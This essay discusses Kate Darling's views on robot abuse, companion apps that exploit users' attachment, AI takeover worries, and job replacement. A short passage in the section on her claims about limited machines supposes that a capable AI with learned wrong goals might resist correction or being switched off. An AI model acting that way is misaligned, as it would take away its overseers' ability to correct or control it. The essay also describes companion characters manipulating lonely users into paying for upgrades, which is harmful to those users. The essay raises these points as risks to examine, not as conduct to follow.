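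Sweeney cites a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues, in which ways of talking that children had practised with artificial agents did not appear to carry over into their conversations with people. This is some evidence that children keep the two apart. But a habit of speech is very different from a habit of cruelty, and a voice assistant does not act as if it is in pain when somebody kicks it. Sweeney adds that adults can discourage bad behaviour without a law. Teaching a child to sacrifice teddy bears in a ceremony is not good parenting, but it is not a crime either.

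### What Darling later said about the evidence

Darling no longer assumes spillover. She told Fridman in 2020 that "we don't have any evidence at all yet". Screaming at a robot might give people a harmless outlet, or it might train what a friend of hers called their "cruelty muscles". She thought society might treat robots like violent games, with some restrictions for children and freedom for adults.

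A year later Selinger asked her whether her views had changed. She said the answers were still missing, and that the last part of *The New Breed* approaches the question through history. In the 1800s, campaigners who could not persuade the public to protect animals for their own sake began to argue that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. They had no evidence for this, but the argument caught on, partly because better-off people were ready to believe that the lower classes beat their animals and might turn on them next. Darling expects laws protecting robots to develop in much the same way.

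This history supports her prediction and weakens the indirect argument, because it shows that the argument can persuade people whether or not it is true. In *Robots are already with us*, a column that BBC Science Focus first ran in August 2023, she wrote that the indirect argument is "only a good argument if we have enough evidence to back it up". Until there was enough evidence, she thought it reasonable to keep robot abuse away from impressionable children.

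### New experiments on spillover

Researchers have since found that dealing with machines can affect how people treat each other, at least briefly. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Participants first played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Their partner was always a program, but the researchers described it as either a bot or a human. Participants then played ten rounds with a real person.

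In the first experiment, the odds that participants would cooperate with the real person were about half as high if they had just played with a supposed bot. Participants also cooperated less after playing with a partner who had always betrayed them, whether or not they had thought that partner was human. Similarly, in a study of 1,261 people, *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) found that those who had worked with an AI rated another person's work more negatively than those who thought they had worked with a human.

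These results make spillover in general more plausible, but nobody in either set of experiments abused a robot. They also give little support to Darling's remedy, because Harrell and Traeger found the drop in cooperation even after controlling for how participants had behaved toward the bot. If merely dealing with a bot makes people less cooperative, a ban on abusing it will not prevent that.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, came closer to testing mistreatment. They told American supervisors to work with ChatGPT while praising it, blaming it, expressing anger or staying neutral. The blame group told it that it should feel ashamed of its answers. Everyone then wrote an email to Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to test a product. Raters scored the blame group's emails 2.08 for hostility on average, compared with 1.21 for the praise group's.

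In the emails, Bernays and colleagues report significant differences only between blaming ChatGPT and praising it, so blame may have made people harsher or praise may have made them gentler. The participants had also just practised scolding on instruction before they had to respond to somebody's mistake. The experiment shows that a tone can carry over from one task to the next within a single session, but not that a person's character changes. It also involved a chatbot, which Darling's definition would not protect.

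### Arguments that do not depend on spillover

Some philosophers think that abusing a robot can be wrong even if it never leads to anything worse. Robert Sparrow, in Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, doubts the evidence for spillover and focuses on what the abuse expresses. Someone who treats "male" robots well and "female" ones badly, or who gleefully beats a robot made to look like a former partner, expresses contempt for real people, whatever they do next. In her 2023 column, Darling cites a related view from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, that people who spend their free time torturing robots are not developing any of the traits that make a good life.

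Ordinary people sometimes reason this way too. In Yang and colleagues' study of abuse videos, the less progressive participants tended to judge the attackers' character. But bad character is a weaker reason for a law than spillover would be. If the man with the dinosaur only shows that he is unpleasant, his neighbours have grounds to avoid him, but it is less clear why the law should punish him.

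Flattery raises a different problem for people who accept the indirect argument. If lifelike robots endanger people's moral habits, the obvious solution is to build fewer of them. Kant had to take the existence of dogs as given, but engineers can choose whether to make a machine that whimpers. Flattery therefore proposes that designers minimise the appearance of sentience unless they have a good reason not to. A transparent panel revealing the circuits would not be enough, since people react to the whimpering even when they know it comes from a machine.

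This is especially awkward for Darling because she had warned that legal protection might make social robots more valuable and speed their spread. A law meant to reduce the danger could then put more of the dangerous robots into homes. Flattery allows exceptions where lifelike features serve an important purpose, such as in health care, and PARO, the robotic seal, is an obvious candidate. Sweeney warns that legal rights would create a regulatory hurdle for robots of this kind, which help dementia patients.

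## What does Darling say about AI hype, risk and regulation?

Darling has argued for years that stories about robots taking over distract people from what companies and governments are already doing with robots and AI. The technology changed greatly over those years, so the dates of her remarks matter.

### Her statements from about 2018 to 2026

In an early comment included in the MIT Media Lab's list of press coverage about her, Darling said she was not so worried about robots "developing their own agenda" and taking over the world. The comment's place in the list dates it to about 2018.

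In early 2020, Lex Fridman asked Darling whether people would abuse robots. She told him that robots were "not even as smart as insects right now", meaning that a robot has no mind to hurt. She expected robots to change many jobs but not to take them all in the next 20 years. She thought the gap between robot and human companions might close someday, but she found it boring to recreate what we already have.

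In another 2020 interview, Kintopia's *AI Won't Take Over Our Jobs―Unless We Design It To*, she said there was "lots of time" before robots took over. Asked whether AI might start creating its own AI, she replied that even if a Go-playing program could produce a better one, Siri still wouldn't understand half of what she asked it. She was much more worried about weapons. Armies could already build systems that pick targets by error-prone facial recognition, and she thought that under current law nobody would be held responsible for a war crime caused by an unforeseeable error in such a system.

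In October 2020, Darling complained in *Ethical issues in AI and robotics* about headlines on whether robots will steal people's jobs, because "robots don't make these decisions". She wrote that her toddler understood context far better than any robot, and that engineers were far from building a "quasi-human". A year later, she told Kozlov in *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots* that the dystopia to fear was "humans exploiting humans".

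In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Darling told Pérez Colomé of *El País*, in *Kate Darling, robot expert*, that the future of AI was "all so speculative". She was surer that people would become attached to machines, and said we shouldn't laugh at those who fall in love with one, because "It's going to be all of us." In 2020 she had thought voice assistants too primitive to make much use of anthropomorphism, but in a later essay for WIRED, quoted by MIT News, she wrote that machines were "suddenly very skilled" at language, one of the cues that lead people to treat them as human.

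In a 2025 episode of the podcast *Life with Machines*, Darling argued that the real danger is that people start treating each other like robots, according to Lenovo's summary, *Life with Machines Ep. 24*. In her Wilson Lecture at Duke on 5 February 2026 (Duke University, *The Future of Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026), she complained that most robot fiction is "the same story", in which humanlike robots come to kill us. She still called it "the wrong analogy" to compare artificial intelligence with human intelligence, Duke Sanford reports.

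### How can a company exploit attachment?

The risk Darling stresses most begins with how easily people bond with machines, even ones that nobody designed for bonding. She told Fridman that over 85 per cent of Roombas have names, and that owners who send one in for repair want the same one back.

Social robots and companion apps (software that converses with a user as a friend or partner) usually depend on the servers of the company that sells them, so the company keeps control after the sale. It can change a product's personality overnight or charge the user a monthly fee to keep it affectionate, which a dog breeder can't do with a dog.

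At Duke, Darling said that some companion apps had used emotional cues to sell upgrades, and that users felt real distress when features disappeared. A company can, for example, have a character tell a lonely man it misses him, then charge him for longer conversations. It can also store what he says about his health and debts, or remove the features he likes best, and he cannot take the character elsewhere. Creative Good's *Sassy AIs are not the problem* quotes a Reddit comment about losing features on the app Replika in 2023. The commenter wrote that users had found a refuge from loneliness, and that it seemed artificial in the end because it was "controlled by people", not because the character was an AI.

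Darling told Fridman in 2020 that she could "pretty much guarantee" companies were designing home assistants to encourage emotional bonds, though she admitted having no inside knowledge. Fridman disagreed because he thought Amazon wanted people to depend on Alexa's services and expected affection for the device to cause more frustration than good. Companion app companies have since made the relationship their product, which supports her view of the industry but not her guess about Amazon.

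A case from autumn 2026, months after her lecture, shows another way to profit from such a bond. Character.AI, a companion service once valued at over $1 billion, announced bankruptcy on 12 October, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Forty-two attorneys general then objected to a sale of users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said that the service would keep running and that the buyer would receive user data, but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

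An adult who confided in a Character.AI character chose to trust one company with those conversations and may now find that another has them. This can happen just because the first company ran out of money while holding something valuable, even if it never planned any manipulation.

### Why does she want regulation?

Darling told her audience at Duke that regulation is the only way to address emotional manipulation, because "No one else has an incentive to do anything." She had explained the reasoning more fully in 2020, when talking about data. Companies want as much data as they can get because it improves their products, and their customers want better products too. Darling told Fridman that her own Alexa had a record of which nappies her family used, which made reordering easy, so she had no reason to ask a lawmaker to intervene. The harm falls on other people, for example when companies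 use such data to target people on low incomes with dubious loans.

Darling does not think this requires bad intentions. She told Fridman that many companies that set up ethics boards sincerely want to know the right answer, a view she expected to be controversial among her colleagues. But good intentions don't change what a company earns by keeping a lonely customer subscribed. She said "Nope" when Kintopia's interviewer asked her in 2020 whether governments would curb unethical data collection.

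"No one else" is too strong, since lawsuits also give companies a financial reason to be careful. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and someone has to be able to identify that harm. A family can sue over a death, but a man who has paid for two years of upgrades because a character seemed sad may not think anyone has wronged him.

Two studies with children give some reason to doubt that better-informed customers are an alternative to regulation. In one of them, *Children's Perspectives of Advertising with Social Robots* (DiPaola, Ostrowski and colleagues, 2022), which Darling co-wrote, 62 children aged 9 to 12 helped design policies for advertising by robots. They wanted robots to advertise through casual conversation, which they thought would be more pleasant and more relevant to them. A child would also find this kind of advertising the hardest to tell apart from a friend's advice.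 The researchers asked what children liked and did not measure whether such advertising works on them, but the answers suggest that a company could give children the advertising they want and still deceive them.

Speaking at Duke, Darling also said that in one teaching study, "the only thing that made a slight difference" to children's trust in a robot was a curriculum on ethics and society. She was almost certainly referring to the experiment in *How does my robot know who I am?* (DiPaola, 2021), a master's thesis for which she was a reader. DiPaola had 75 fourth and fifth graders live for eight weeks with Jibo, a talking tabletop robot. One group took a six-week online course on how social robots work and how they affect society. Another learned to program Jibo, a third did some of both, and the fourth had no lessons.

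On a quiz about what Jibo could do, average scores rose by more than a point in each group that had lessons and hardly changed in the group that had none. But the lessons did not make children feel less close to the robot or use it less. Among those who took only the course on robots and society, average closeness rose from 3.83 to 4.56 on a seven-point scale by the middle of the study, then fell to 4.28. Children who had studied robots and society did rate Jibo less trustworthy than the others did, which is the difference Darling mentioned.

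The result for trust is modest evidence. A gap that large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and DiPaola tested many other outcomes. The children rated Jibo's trustworthiness only at the end, so there are no earlier ratings for comparison. Children who could not make the class times or did not want lessons joined the group without lessons, so the groups may have differed from the start.

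According to Duke Sanford's account of the lecture, teaching children about the incentives behind robots mattered more than explaining the mechanics. The experiment cannot cleanly separate the two, because the course on society also covered computer vision and machine learning, and the programming course included a class on ethical design.

The finding about closeness matters more for regulation. If weeks of lessons leave a child just as attached to a robot, a warning on the box is unlikely to do better. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) raises a similar worry about a robot for autistic children, who may come to believe over many sessions in a social relationship that the robot cannot have. A parent's consent to the sessions does not correct that belief.

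### Which of her claims depend on limited machines?

Darling's 2020 remarks about what AI could not do are out of date. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. The problem, which concerns the limits of efficient computation, had been open since the late 1970s. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Darling's answer about AI creating AI is out of date too. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, though people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of the changes.

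This removes one reason for her calm about a takeover, that machines were still too limited to worry about. Her other reason, that takeover stories distract people from present choices, does not depend on machines being weak, but it does assume that a takeover is unlikely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). If he is even roughly right, discussing a takeover is not a distraction.

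Researchers can share this worry without imagining the humanoid villain that Darling complains about. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully check what goals a system has learned. A capable system with the wrong goal might resist correction even without a body or any hatred of people. Darling's reply that humans make the decisions is true of building and releasing such a system, but it may not be true afterwards if people can no longer switch the system off or change what it does.

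Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and he judges current models to be low-risk, so his view is no reason to neglect the companion apps that people use today. Darling's argument about incentives also applies to the risk he fears. A company that delays a powerful model to test it bears the cost of the delay, but most of the people the testing protects are not its customers.

Darling's warning about exploitation also applies to more capable machines, because a companion that is more fluent and remembers more is better at forming a bond with its user and exploiting it.

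### Is replacing workers a choice?

In her 2020 essay, Darling called replacing workers short-sighted, because companies would gain more by using machines to help people do a better job. She told Kintopia that cash machines had taken over simple requests and freed bank tellers for more complicated ones. Patent offices were exploring AI that searches for earlier inventions while human examiners judge whether those inventions matter. She accepted replacement in dangerous or dull jobs, provided that measures such as retraining softened the harm.

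Call centres are a fair test because chatbots can answer routine questions. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that call centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but this does not prove that chatbots caused it. Yet the Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The same technology has had different results in different places, as Darling would expect, although some of the difference may come from companies moving work to cheaper countries.

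It is less clear who is choosing. The owner of a call centre may want to keep her staff, but if a rival offers her clients a chatbot at a tenth of the price, she will lose the contracts. Darling partly allows for this by blaming an "unbridled capitalist system" as well as individual firms. Her claim is more convincing about governments, which can change the costs that every firm faces.

Her claim that replacement is short-sighted depends on the machines being limited. A firm gains from combining people with AI only while the people add something the AI lacks. If a chatbot handled the difficult calls as well as the easy ones, a firm that cut its staff would still be making a choice, but not a short-sighted one by its own standards. A headline on one of her BBC Science Focus columns said that AI image generators "will help artists, not replace them", but nobody can promise that if the outcome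 depends on what companies choose.

Governments would still have to decide who bears the cost. Revelio Labs found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call-centre workers who leave their jobs find others in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.
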